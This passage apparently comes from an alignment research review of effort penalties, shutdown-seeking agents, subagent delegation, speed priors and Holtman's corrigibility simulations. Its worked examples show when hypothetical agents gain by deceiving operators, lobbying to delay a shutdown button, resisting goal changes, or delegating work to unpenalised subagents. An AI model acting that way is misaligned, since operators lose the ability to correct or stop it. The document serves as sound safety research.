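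The rule also misses effort spent in training, which is itself a search for behaviour that earns reward. If persuading people raised the reward during training, the finished agent may already have learned persuasive phrases, and *E*(*A*) doesn't include the effort of finding them. A typical language model uses about as much computation to produce a persuasive sentence as a dull one of the same length.

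The remaining claim is narrower but still useful. If manipulating a particular group of operators requires long and original planning while the agent is running, and the effort measure includes that planning, the rule gives the agent no reason to start. This partly answers an objection from Soares and colleagues, who compared penalty terms for manipulation to fitting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns the bread, where the heating coil stays on and the new part competes with it. Although the incentive to manipulate remains below the effort threshold, Goldstein's rule removes it above the threshold, because the agent sees no gain in a more rewarding goal that takes that much effort to reach.

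### Costly resistance to a change

The threshold does not deter the agent from manipulating people into leaving it as it is, because hard actions count only for how well they serve its present goal. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the agent is "realistic" above the threshold, so it protects the goal it has.

In the plain switch from paperclips to staples at 1 each, complying is worth 500 to the agent. If it uses 400 units of effort to deceive its operators into dropping the plan, it makes 1,000 paperclips. Deception is above the threshold, so the agent evaluates it by the present goal and values it at 1,000. The agent would deceive them even if this used up the time for 499 of the remaining 500 paperclips. Moving the threshold changes nothing, because an agent that keeps its goal has the same utility function before and after.

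Resistance can also be worthwhile when it might fail. If the operators have a 50% chance of making the switch when the agent is honest, honesty is worth 750. Suppose that misleading them reduces the chance to 10%, but the agent makes *c* fewer paperclips whenever it keeps its goal. Misleading them is then worth 0.9 × (1,000 − *c*) + 0.1 × 500, which is more than 750 if *c* is below about 222.

Only sweetening reduces the incentive. With equal weights, the agent would give up at most the following to be certain of avoiding the switch.

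| Utility per staple | Value of complying | Paperclips it would give up to avoid the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | up to 500 |
| 2 | 750 | up to 250 |
| 3 | 1,000 | none |
| 10 | 2,750 | none |

Goldstein offers the threshold as a remedy for agents that seek new goals and relies on sweetening to make them accept the goals they are offered, so this is more a gap between two parts of his design than a mistake in either. But in an emergency, when operators most need to change the agent's goal, they may not have had time to work out how much to sweeten the new one, and the agent can put any amount of effort into stopping them.

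Low-effort resistance also gets past the defence. A remark that makes the plain switch one percentage point less likely is worth 5 to the agent. Changing the weights cannot remove this reward, because the weights do not affect the value of the plain switch.

A direct penalty of *λ* per unit of effort would at least discourage resistance. To outweigh the 500 that the agent gains by deceiving its operators, *λ* would have to be at least about 1.27. But if making 500 paperclips takes 1,500 units of effort, the agent will stop making them once *λ* exceeds a third, so a penalty high enough to prevent the deception would also prevent the work.

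The threshold can even make a willing agent reluctant. If the operators offer staples at 10 each but ask the agent to help with the changeover, and its share takes 120 units of effort, it will evaluate the work by its present goal and refuse. The same applies to repairing a broken mechanism for changing its goals, which Soares and colleagues expect a corrigible agent to do. Operators who rely on an effort threshold therefore have to do the hard parts of every correction themselves.

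### Agents that want to be shut down

The problem of manipulation also arises in Goldstein's later work with Pamela Robinson on shutdown-seeking agents. Such an agent wants to be shut down from the start, so it has the same reason to influence its operators as an agent that wants a more rewarding goal. Goldstein and Robinson rely on useful work being the easiest route to shutdown, rather than on an effort threshold. For example, the shutdown button could be in a safe that the operators open once the agent has done enough work. If the agent learns to hack, it will use this ability to open the safe.

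They distinguish two versions of the objection that the agent will manipulate people into shutting it down. The agent could do harm in order to be shut down, which would make it unsafe, or people could shut it down so often that it would be useless. They treat both as problems in designing the agent's surroundings. They say that to make manipulation a decisive objection, a critic would have to show that no suitable surroundings are possible.

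One of their suggestions is a "slow shutdown" for an agent that misbehaves. The operators would cut its computation until it is almost off, leaving it too little to keep manipulating them or to speed things up, so misbehaviour would be a poor way of reaching its goal. But operators could hardly leave a dangerous agent running, even slowly, in the middle of an attack. An agent that understood this would have a reason to do something bad enough to make them switch it off at once.

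Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using these agents only during development. Once developers had tested their methods on agents that fail safely, they could build others with ordinary goals for actual use. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the later agents would no longer shut themselves down when they acquired a dangerous ability. Those agents would also have the ordinary reason to resist correction.

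A shutdown-seeking agent compares the effort of manipulating people with the effort of its task, so harder tasks make manipulation more attractive. If a research project takes 10,000 units of effort and frightening the operators takes 50, it will frighten them. Goldstein's threshold agent instead compares the effort of manipulation with a fixed limit, so the difficulty of its task usually makes no difference. However, the shutdown-seeking agent does not need sweetening, at least for the one change it already wants. For every other change, it has the same weakness as the threshold agent. Goldstein and Robinson concede that it may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, since without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. They regard this as acceptable because people can still switch it off.

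Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the same idea by placing the off switch between two sandboxes, or closed computing environments, one inside the other. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any ability people would worry about could quickly escape and press the switch. To guard against manipulation, the designers could also let the agent out of the inner sandbox if it solves a puzzle about what other people think. Conitzer adds that these puzzles should be easier than manipulating the people the agent deals with.

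Goldstein's threshold also needs this ordering, with the permitted route easier than the manipulative one. Designers can choose how hard a puzzle is and give the agent easier ones if they are unsure. They still have to judge how easily the agent could manipulate people, and Conitzer admits that they may get some of these judgements wrong. He would also prefer puzzles that an agent either solves immediately or never solves. Otherwise it might waste time on them, or succeed years later, when people have come to depend on it.

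Conitzer sketches a proof that developers who follow this approach will never create a dangerous agent, but the proof relies on four strong assumptions. The first is that for every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set is already enough to escape the inner sandbox. The others are that developers test an agent with abilities between the two before they build anything stronger, that this agent presses the switch immediately, and that the developers then stop. An effort threshold also needs something like the first two assumptions, because its designers have to notice that manipulation is getting easier before the effort it takes falls below the threshold.

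## What could be measured as effort

So far *E*(*A*), the effort of an action, has been a number in invented units. Holtman asked in his comments how designers could implement it. In reply, Goldstein suggested measuring how much computation each action uses, or splitting each action into basic actions and counting those. He called both ideas "sketchy", but he points out in his draft that developers will have other reasons to build AIs that monitor their own use of computation.

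Effort could be measured by at least three other quantities: energy, resources forgone (what the agent could have done with the same time and materials), and distance from a default policy. The last is how much more likely the agent is to take an action than it would be under some standard pattern of behaviour.

### Five measures and three actions

In a hypothetical example, a language model manages a paperclip factory. It can send its operators a one-page report that is honest or a one-page lie that is persuasive, and it can spend a week running the factory. Either page takes 1,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The week takes 10 million tokens and 5,000 separate messages and commands. In this example, the model uses 200 billion arithmetic operations per token and writes 50 tokens a second, and its chips do 500 billion operations per joule. The default policy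 would send the honest report half the time and the lie one time in a thousand. Distance from the default is measured in bits, with one bit for each doubling of an action's probability.

| Effort measure | Honest report | Persuasive lie | Week of useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 200 trillion operations | 200 trillion operations | 2 million trillion operations |
| Basic actions | 1 | 1 | 5,000 |
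| Energy | 400 joules | 400 joules | 4 million joules |
| Resources forgone (the model's time) | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 56 hours |
| Distance from the default policy | 1 bit | 10 bits | 0 bits if the model works as the default would; 5,000 if it makes each choice twice as likely |

If effort is measured by computation, the lie takes as much effort as the honest report, and the week's work takes 10,000 times as much. A penalty per operation high enough to deter the lie would also stop the work, unless the work is worth more than 10,000 times what the model gains by lying. Even if the model thinks for 20,000 tokens before it lies, which makes the lie take 21 times as much computation as the report, the work still takes about 480 times as much as the lie.

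Lies may also take effort to maintain. Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Scheming AIs* that an innocent suspect only has to remember the night of the murder, while the murderer has to invent an account and keep it consistent. This raises the effort of lying to people who check, but it adds no effort to manipulation that relies on leading questions, good timing or a selection of true facts.

Computation is the easiest of the five to penalise, because engineers already penalise it. Megan Kinniment, in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, cites a method by Alex Graves in which a network controls how long it computes and training penalises it for taking longer. But a rule that compares possible actions needs a forecast of the computation each will take, and there is often no way to know how much computation a problem needs before solving it.

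A count of basic actions depends on what counts as basic. If the unit is a command, starting a program that sends 10,000 messages can count as one action. If the unit is a token, the count is just a measure of computation. If the unit covers only what the model does in the world, its thinking isn't counted.

In a comment on *Laziness in AI*, a forum post that proposes penalising hard work, a reader suggests that an AI could measure effort by predicting how many joules each of its possible goals would take. An AI that values smiles would then speak kindly to people, because that takes far less energy than wiring up their facial muscles. But the same reasoning favours lying, because talking to people is one of the lowest-energy ways to change anything. The reader also suggests minimising the computation that goes into planning, so that plans stay simple enough for humans to follow, but a plan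 to lie to someone can also be very simple.

The resources an agent forgoes by manipulating someone depend on what else it could be doing. If the factory closes at night, the model forgoes no paperclips by lying at midnight. If the lie gets it a bigger budget, the loss is negative. An ordinary agent already takes this loss into account, so penalising it mostly counts the same loss twice.

Distance from a default policy is the only one of the five measures that can give the lie a higher score than the work. This happens only if the default rarely lies and the model works much as the default would. A model that improves slightly on the default in all 5,000 of its choices moves much further from it than one that tells a single lie. The measure also needs a default that does not manipulate people, but a policy learned from human writing will often flatter them and slant its arguments.

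A related design limits the distance from the default policy instead of penalising it. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of the outcomes it could expect. If that 1% is drawn from the default policy's actions, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under that policy. A manipulation that the default policy would choose with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per decision then has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one such manipulation could still be as high as 63%.

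The timing of a penalty matters as well as the unit. *Laziness in AI* proposes that half of an AI's utility should depend on not working too hard in the next hour, half of the remainder on the hour after, and so on. The tenth hour accounts for less than 0.1% of the total. An AI with this utility function would put off anything strenuous, including honest work or a campaign to influence its operators, until the penalty had almost disappeared.

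### Effort laundering

Goldstein measures the effort of actions because measuring outcomes would allow effort laundering, where an agent gets a new goal as a side effect of other work. Suppose operators request a report that takes 200 units of effort, and with 5 more units the agent can slant it to make them more eager to change its goal. The effort of influencing them could be counted as 5 units, because the slant added only that much, or as 205, because the agent needed a report to slant. If designers choose the lower figure, the agent can make almost any influence appear to take little effort by attaching it to requested work.

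The whole action has a definite effort of 205, but a plain report takes 200, so the figure hardly depends on whether the agent manipulates anyone. Under Goldstein's rule, an effort threshold of 300 would give the slanted report full credit for the new goal. A threshold of 100 would give it none, but only because the report is long, and a short message with a slanted paragraph could still fall below that threshold and get full credit.

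Designers could isolate the 5 units by comparing the report with an honest one that does the same job. But they would then need a way to tell which report was honest, and the main attraction of an effort penalty was that nobody had to recognise manipulation.

### Agents that get others to do the work

A more serious weakness of all these measures is that they count only one agent's effort, so an agent penalised for effort can build or hire another that is not.

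For the paperclip agent, a switch to staples was worth 2,750 and keeping its present goal was worth 1,000. Suppose the agent now loses 5 units of utility per unit of effort. Persuading its operators to make the switch takes 400 units of effort, so persuasion is worth only 750 and the agent leaves them alone. But if it can use 10 units of effort to start a second agent, with no such penalty, and tell it to do the persuading, the switch is worth 2,700 to the first agent, however much effort the second agent uses. A threshold or a budget of 100 units of effort also fails, because 10 is well below the limit.

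People noticed early that an AI could hand work to other agents. A reader commented on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that an AI with a modest target can often reach it by building a "maximising resource-gathering minion", which may carry on unsupervised afterwards. The reader had discussed the problem in a 2009 essay. In April 2015, in another discussion of Armstrong's work, someone asked whether minimising processor cycles would make an AI lazy. The reply was that the AI could use a few cycles to create subagents without that restriction.

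Armstrong generalised the point later that year in *The subagent problem is really hard*. If an AI has to achieve something within a certain number of cycles, it can create a subagent that has the same goal but no such limit, as long as creating the subagent fits within the limit. The AI can get around limits on energy in the same way. It has no reason to switch the subagent off when the job is done. *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) extends the argument to limits on negentropy, the physical order that any process uses up. A reader of Kinniment's post proposed negentropy as the measure of effort because it would make the system "genuinely bounded", but the bound would apply only to the system that the designers were measuring.

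The argument reappears in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* describes someone who hates doing more work than necessary and sees a reasonable chance to create a harder-working servant to do all of it from then on. A shorter entry, *Can we just make it lazy?*, adds that a lazy AI wouldn't mind curing its own laziness if there were a sufficiently lazy way to do it.

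The supplement also predicts that training would produce only a "surface patch" of laziness, which would not last in an AI able to cure cancer. The problem of delegation would remain even if this forecast were wrong, because an AI with a deep and lasting dislike of effort would have even more to gain by passing the work on.

Delegation takes some effort. An agent that copies itself also copies its dislike of effort, and training a new agent without that dislike could be a large project with an unreliable result. The argument that an agent can avoid an effort penalty by delegating is much stronger where capable agents are already available, because the first agent then only has to write the instructions.

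The problem of work done by subagents is greatest when the subagent is a person. Armstrong asks whether "an employee or a seduced human" counts as a subagent. If the paperclip agent uses 10 units to win over one operator, who then spends a month persuading the others, the operator's month adds nothing to the agent's effort. An effort penalty can therefore encourage manipulation, because an agent can save a lot of effort by getting people to do things.

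### Counting the effort of subagents

The obvious fix is to add the effort of every subagent to that of the agent that called it. Developers could partly do this by metering every model that an agent calls on their own machines, but this would miss the effort of outside services and people.

Counting human thinking as effort creates a different problem. Kinniment notes that it is hard to write a penalty that makes an agent responsible for the thinking it delegates but not for all future human thinking. For example, if an agent honestly reports a serious fault, fifty people might have to think hard for a day. If their thinking counted as the agent's effort, the agent would receive a smaller penalty for telling a reassuring lie that let them all go home.

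A narrower rule would have to define a subagent, which Armstrong considers almost impossible. He asks whether the term covers a corporation, a thousand pieces of code that occasionally communicate, or a pile of rocks with water running through it, which could be conceptual art or a slow computer. The best definition he has found is a reactive intelligence that can plan, but an AI bound by that definition would build subagents that did not react in the specified way.

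Armstrong also tried to measure how much information a subagent processes. In his example, an AI called Clippy is about to be put to sleep, and a paperclip lies behind one of a hundred doors. Opening one door seals the rest. Clippy can program a robot to open a door at random, which gives it a 1% chance, or to listen for an announcement of the right door, which gives it a 100% chance. The difference shows that the second robot acts more like an agent. Armstrong then adds a human guard. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to aim, and an unarmed one has to negotiate, seduce or trick its way past. The unarmed robot scores highest on this measure, so a penalty based on it would discourage manipulation, but the bomb would draw the smallest penalty. Armstrong expected the approach to fail without some further idea.

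*Detecting agents and subagents* (2015) looks for importance instead, defining an agent as the part of the world that would be most valuable to know about or change at a given moment. If importance suddenly jumps from one place to another, the agent has probably created a subagent. One way to cheat would be to base an AI's behaviour on the positions of all the atoms in the solar system, which would make every atom important. Armstrong answers that the atoms would lose this importance if the AI were removed. A reader objected that he had defined powerful things rather than agents. This is a serious limitation for detecting manipulation, because a program that sends a few well-chosen messages may look unimportant until the operators have changed their minds. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) explains that subagents also cause problems for impact penalties.

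### Stopping at good enough

Subagents would matter less if agents had no use for the extra work. Mild optimization means doing a job adequately and then stopping. In Arbital's example, an AI asked to paint one car pink paints it without also trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

A modest goal does not by itself limit an agent's effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives the example of the broomstick from Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. Suppose the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. Even when the cauldron looks full, the broomstick's cameras or memory might be faulty, so the probability that the cauldron is full never quite reaches 1, and another bucket always raises it a little. The broomstick therefore keeps pouring and floods the workshop. *Mild optimization* makes the general point that an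 agent will use all the energy it can get if one more erg always improves its prospects.

An effort penalty can stop the flooding. Suppose each bucket takes one unit of effort, the penalty is 0.001 per unit, and each bucket removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. At 99% certainty, another bucket adds 0.009, which is more than the penalty, so the broomstick pours it. At 99.9%, another bucket would add only 0.0009, so it stops. But if it can start a second broomstick that has no penalty, the flooding resumes.

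Satisficing is another way to make an agent stop. A satisficer accepts any plan that reaches a set level of expected utility, such as a 95% chance of a full cauldron. According to Arbital, this makes the job bounded, but the rule still permits excess effort. A satisficer could accept a plan that floods the workshop, because that plan also has at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron.

A satisficer may also turn itself into a maximiser. Armstrong argued in 2011 that having a maximiser of some utility function around leads to at least as much expected utility as having a satisficer. So if reaching the target takes a complicated plan and self-modification is simple, the easier route is to become a maximiser and let that agent do the planning. Readers objected that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change, but one of them gave an example of a satisficer that does have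 a reason. Sally wants at least 9 paperclips on average and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she refuses the 9. She would accept the 9 as a satisficer, for an average of 8.5, but hold out for the 10 as a maximiser, for an average of 9. She therefore has to become a maximiser to reach her target.

Sally would not need to rewrite herself if she chose a whole strategy in advance, but then she would already be acting like a maximiser. In Arbital's terms, satisficing is "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable", meaning that a satisficer approves of its own way of thinking but also of others. An ordinary satisficer may be indifferent between them, but an effort penalty can make it prefer the one that takes less effort. If careful planning takes 300 units of effort and switching on a maximising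 routine takes 3, the agent will switch the routine on, unless the penalty also covers what the routine does afterwards. The quantilizer has some advantage here because it is not as ready to turn itself into a maximiser.

### Whether a cost on thinking protects itself

Kinniment accepts that designers will probably never write a penalty on thinking without loopholes, but she argues that even a poor one may partly prevent agents from getting round it. An agent has to search for a way round the penalty, and the penalty also applies to that search, so the agent may settle for an acceptable honest plan before it finds the loophole. Goldstein makes a similar claim about his effort threshold, but Kinniment works hers out in a model.

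The model resembles a machine that sells tickets, each with a random number between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets at a price *c* each and cash in the best one. If the best so far is *x*, another ticket improves it by (1 − *x*)²/2 on average, so the player should stop once *x* is above 1 − √(2*c*). At a price of 0.005, the player should stop once *x* is above 0.9. If the tickets are plans, an agent that maximises its expected utility will behave like a satisficer, because it loses some utility by looking for more plans. Kinniment suggests that this kind of mildness might be stable, since the agent has no separate stopping rule that it would want to remove.

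The model can also test her claim about loopholes. Suppose one plan in a thousand evades the penalty by delegating, the agent always finds such a plan acceptable, and it takes the first acceptable plan it sees.

| Cost of examining a plan | Agent accepts plans worth more than | Chance of evasion per decision | Chance over 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 9.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 1.0% | 63% |
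| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.2% | 18% |

The penalty gives real protection, because without it an agent would keep searching until it found the loophole. But the protection wears off with repetition, and the penalty reduces the quality of honest work. With an effort penalty of 0.125, the average honest plan that the agent accepts is worth only 0.75. Kinniment acknowledges that if the chance of escape stays constant, escape becomes nearly certain over time. She adds that a partial escape lowers the penalty on thinking, which makes further escape more likely, so the change from mild to extreme behaviour could be sudden.

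The figures also depend on the agent not knowing how valuable a loophole would be. Finding one takes 1,000 plans on average, which at a penalty of 0.005 per plan adds up to 5. If the loophole is worth more than 6, an agent that knows the odds will keep searching even when it already has a perfect honest plan worth 1. Kinniment expects delegation to be "extremely good" by the agent's own standard, so this is the relevant case. A model trained on human writing also doesn't need to search for the idea of asking somebody else to do the work.

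She does not expect a straightforward version to make real agents reliably mild, and she describes her optimism about the general direction as weak to moderate. One difficulty is that a practical penalty would probably cover the computation used to carry out a plan as well as to choose it, which would favour simple plans of every kind. If the penalty were too high for the task, the agent might do best to give up and turn itself off.

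### Penalising computation during training

Developers can also penalise computation during training, in the hope of never producing a deceptive model, meaning one that pretends to share their goal so that it can pursue another later. A tendency of training to favour programs that compute less is called a speed prior. Evan Hubinger gives the case for it in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). Honest and deceptive models both have to work out how to do the task, but a deceptive one must also work out that doing so serves its hidden goal.

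*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) argues for penalising average computation instead of setting a maximum. Suppose half the training tasks need 10 steps and half need 100. A deceptive program can use 20 extra steps on every easy task without exceeding a limit of 100. But this raises its average from 55 steps to 65, so a penalty on the average puts it at a disadvantage. The post suggests letting a network vary its number of passes over a problem or answer from an earlier layer. It also warns that an already deceptive program could sabotage its early answers to get more computation.

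Carlsmith estimates how large the disadvantage might be. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence per input. If deciding to play along with training takes ten steps, deception uses about 0.1% of the computation. He estimates that a simpler hidden goal would save at most 0.0001% of the network's parameters, and concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs this saving. A model would need further computation to check whether it was time to escape, and more still if it were sabotaging its developers' work in the meantime.

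He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy", and 0.1% is small enough for other influences to outweigh, such as when the developers stop training. The ten steps might also run in parallel with useful ones. In a standard network of fixed size, deception only slightly reduces the capacity left for the task and does not make the model run for longer.

Hubinger has three replies to the case he presents. Training that favours speed alone tends to produce a table of memorised answers, so developers also have to favour simplicity, and a deceptive model may be simpler than an honest one. A model with memory can store the conclusion that it should play along, and then it only has to look it up. A fast model may itself search for a way to do the task. That search is likely to find simple programs before fast ones, and the simple ones may be deceptive.

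A strong preference for speed also harms ordinary performance. Hubinger describes a model trained to predict bouncing spheres. If the spheres in its training data collide only with their neighbours, the fastest program checks only neighbours, and it fails once the spheres mix. He still thought that favouring speed more would probably improve safety. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of his later work, agrees that deceptive models use more computation but concludes that penalising computation is unlikely to be viable, because the resulting models would not be competitive.

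The argument from speed covers only deception that is useless for the training task. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* excludes from its definition of misbehaviour anything that improves a program's measured performance. Manipulating evaluators often improves measured performance, so the argument often doesn't cover it. If a model needs a million tokens to finish a job but only a thousand to convince its evaluators that it has finished, a penalty on computation favours convincing them.

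## Simulated lobbying: how high the cost must be

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* simulates an agent that loses some output whenever it tries to influence people. The simulation is simple enough that we can calculate how large this loss must be to make the agent stop.

### The car factory

The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric ones. People prefer petrol cars at first because they are cheaper, but gradually discover their disadvantages. If the agent leaves them alone, they press a button at the end of step 6 to stop petrol production. Each petrol car is worth 2 units of reward to the agent before the button press and −2 afterwards, and an electric car is always worth 1. The agent therefore earns 20 units per step before the press and 10 per step after it, so it gains from a later press. Holtman suggests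 thinking of the press as a new law and the rewards as profit margins.

In any step, the agent can also lobby for an earlier or later press. If it does, it builds 9 petrol cars instead of 10 and so loses 2 units. Its lobbying power is the number of steps by which one lobbying action moves the press. This single number stands for the agent's intelligence, people's ability to resist lobbying and the loopholes in any rules against it.

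The agent predicts the future perfectly and chooses the best plan without having to learn anything, with each step's reward counting 10% less than the one before. The results therefore show which plans earn the most reward, rather than how well a real system would lobby.

| Lobbying power | Lobbying actions | When people press the button |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | after step 6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | after step 7 |
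| 0.3 | 4 | after step 8 |
| 0.5 | 11 | after step 12 |
| 0.8 | 23 | after step 25 |
| 1 | 19 | after step 25 |
| 2 | 10 | never |
| 5 | 4 | never |

Holtman tried fifteen levels of lobbying power between 0.1 and 5. At every level, the agent lobbied for a later press, even though this meant losing one car in ten.

The amount of lobbying is a poor guide to its effect. An agent with a power of 0.8 lobbies in 23 of the 25 steps, while an agent with a power of 5 lobbies only four times and people never press its button. A budget of ten lobbying actions would limit the weaker agent, and people would then press its button after step 14, but the budget would not affect the stronger agent.

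### The price that would deter lobbying

The paper does not calculate how large the penalty must be to deter lobbying, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Without discounting, each step of delay gains the agent 10 units, because it earns 20 instead of 10. One lobbying action therefore gains the agent 10 times its lobbying power, so the penalty per action must be at least that large.

The next table compares this estimate with one that includes discounting, for an agent that lobbies just before the press is due.

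| Lobbying power | Deterrent price without discounting | Deterrent price with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 20 | 17 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 |
| 5 | 50 | 37 |

The actual penalty for lobbying is 2, and a full step of production earns only 20. At a power of 5, the agent would therefore lobby even if it had to close the factory for a whole step each time. Without discounting, four such closures would leave it with 21 productive steps and 420 units in total, while honest behaviour would earn 310. Discounting lowers the penalty needed to deter lobbying, but not enough to change this result.

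Very weak agents also lobby because time in the simulation comes in whole steps. At a power of 0.1, one action should be worth only 1 unit, which is less than the effort penalty. But people can press the button only at the end of a step, so a tenth of a step's delay moves the press from step 6 to step 7, and the agent gains 10. Another step of delay would take ten more actions, so the agent stops after one action. Real decisions often have similar deadlines. If a committee meets once a month, an agent that delays a report by an hour may gain a month.

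The agent with a power of 0.3 stops after four actions because of discounting. Three more actions would cost 6 units and gain it another 10, but it would have to start lobbying in step 2 for a gain in step 9. Discounted to the start, the extra cost is about 3.94 and the extra gain about 3.87, so the extra lobbying is not quite worthwhile.

A general effort penalty may not be able to add the missing cost to lobbying. If lobbying takes as much effort as building the car it replaces, the penalty reduces the value of a lobbying step and an ordinary step equally, just as a penalty on computation applies equally to a lie and an honest report.

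### Changing the reward for electric cars

The incentive can also be removed by making the agent earn as much after the press as before it. Holtman set lobbying power at 0.6 and varied the reward for each electric car built after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press at 1.5 units or less, did not lobby at 2, and lobbied for an earlier press at 2.5 or more.

The cost of lobbying leaves some room for error, as Soares and colleagues noted for shutdown. By the same discounted calculation, the agent should behave honestly if the reward is between about 1.78 and 2.47.

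The designers would have to choose the reward before they started the agent, because if people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about the amount. Armstrong solves this by having the agent calculate the right compensation itself when people press the button.

### The correction function

Holtman worked out this calculation in detail. In the first step after the press, the agent receives a one-off correction of

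*f* = *N* − *S*.

Here *N* is the reward that an agent with the old goal could expect from that moment on, and *S* is the same quantity for an agent with the new goal.

Adding *N* compensates the agent for the petrol cars it can no longer profitably build. Subtracting *S* cancels the rewards it will get from electric cars, so it has no reason to make people press the button sooner to get them. Once people press the button, the agent receives *N* − *S* and goes on to earn *S*, for a total of *N*. It therefore expects the same future reward whether or not people press the button.

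Suppose people press the button after step 6, and ignore discounting. The agent has earned 120 units, and 19 steps remain. *N* is 380 and *S* is 190, so the correction is 190. The agent earns another 190 from electric cars and finishes with 500 units. If it has a lobbying power of 5 and lobbies once in step 6, people press the button after step 11 instead. By then it has earned 218 units, and 14 steps remain. The correction is 140 and the electric cars earn another 140, so it finishes with 498 units. The difference of 2 units is the value of the one car it lost by lobbying.

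The correction does not weaken the agent's response to the button. After the press, the agent's choices cannot change *N* or *S*, so it does best by building electric cars. In Holtman's runs with the correction, at powers of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, the agent built petrol cars for six steps without lobbying and then switched to electric ones.

Small changes to the formula can bring the lobbying back. Holtman also tested a function based on the one in *Corrigibility*, which estimates the agent's prospects on the condition that nobody presses the button. When the agent is certain that somebody will press it, that condition has zero probability, so the estimate is undefined. The simulator treated undefined values as zero, and the agent lobbied much as it had without a correction. Holtman now thinks Soares and colleagues failed because they used a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual,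 a calculation of what would happen if the agent's situation were different.

Removing the condition made the function work at lobbying powers of 0.2 and 0.5, but from 1 upwards the agent lobbied for an earlier press. Without the condition, the function again counts the last step before the press under both goals. If the agent builds nine petrol cars in that step, they are worth 18 units under the old goal and −18 under the new one, so the agent receives an unintended bonus of 36. Because of discounting, this bonus is worth more the earlier it comes. The cost of lobbying outweighs the benefit at low lobbying power but not at high power, so an agent tested only at low power would have looked safe.

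### Conditions and side effects

Holtman proved that, under certain conditions, the corrected agent acts like one with the old goal before the button press and like one with the new goal after it. The agent must be able to keep its reward function intact, its rewards must not depend on which version of the agent earns them, and its surroundings must not react to which reward function it is running.

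Without the last condition, the agent can gain by building a device that checks the agent's computer for the new goal's reward function and slows electric-car production if it finds it. The real agent never runs that function by itself, so the device never goes off. But the agent calculates *S* for a hypothetical agent that does run it. There the device cuts production, which lowers *S* and raises the compensation. The agent then lobbies for an earlier press to get the extra compensation sooner.

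Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage and offers two remedies. Designers could put shielding and noise generators around the computer, so that the device would almost never work and would not be worth building. However, an agent with a mistaken idea of physics might build the device anyway because it believed it had found a way through the shielding. The better remedy changes how the agent calculates *N* and *S*, so that the imagined agents have the same reward function in their computers as the real one and the device has nothing to detect.

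Like the design that Soares and colleagues studied, the corrected agent plans as if nobody will press the button. In one run, it spends step 6 doubling its capacity to build petrol cars, which it will never use. In another, it does not give up one car in step 3, even though doing so would stop a process that will end its ability to build electric cars in step 10. Holtman fixed this with a second penalty of 10,000 units, which applies whenever an agent with the new goal could expect a reward of less than 5. The agent then gave up the car. Under an ordinary effort penalty, the agent could prepare for a press, but it could also lobby if the penalty were too low to deter it.

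### A small cost is enough for an indifferent agent

An agent that gains nothing from whether the button is pressed or not needs only a very weak reason to leave it alone. Holtman tested this by letting the corrected agent, in step 3, press the button itself or disable it permanently. Either action multiplied that step's car production by a factor.

| Production in step 3 | What the agent does |
|---|---|
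| 98% or 99% of normal | leaves the button alone |
| 100% | is indifferent between leaving it, pressing it and disabling it |
| 101% or 102% | presses or disables it |

With the correction, a loss of 0.2 units, or 1% of one step's production, can outweigh the agent's incentive to disable the button. Without it, disabling the button would gain the agent 190 units, ignoring discounting, so the penalty would have to be very high.

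At exactly 100%, the agent's rewards don't favour any of the three options, so it might choose any of them, and manipulation that takes no extra effort remains possible. At 101%, the agent always interferes, because the correction removes only the incentive that comes from the change of goal, not any other benefit of pressing or disabling the button.

Holtman therefore wants designers to make interference require a lot of physical resources. In one design, a remote centre keeps sending the agent signed permission to continue with its old goal, and people press the button by stopping the messages. To disable this button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key, and either would use resources that it could put into building cars. In a later comment, Holtman described such designs as a way to strengthen the indifference that the reward function produces.

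Goldstein also relies on operators to make unwanted changes difficult, but his agent still wants those changes, so the difficulty has to reach the effort threshold. If the agent were indifferent, any difficulty greater than zero would be enough.

The same reasoning applies to subagents. With the correction alone, the agent has no preference between a second assembly line that obeys a stop signal and one that doesn't, provided both cost the same to build. Holtman suggests that society could make components for stoppable subagents cheaper. If buying components were the agent's easiest way to build a subagent, it would then choose the stoppable kind to save money.

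A small penalty is not enough when the agent has another reason to influence people. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent whose goals people can repeatedly change through an input terminal. The paper also includes a case in which an agent meets all the formal requirements and still does some "lobbying for other reasons". For example, a factory agent that earned its reward from sales might advertise petrol cars, and the advertisements might also delay the button press. The correction would not discourage this, because the agent would earn reward from the sales themselves.

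### What happens when the correction is slightly wrong

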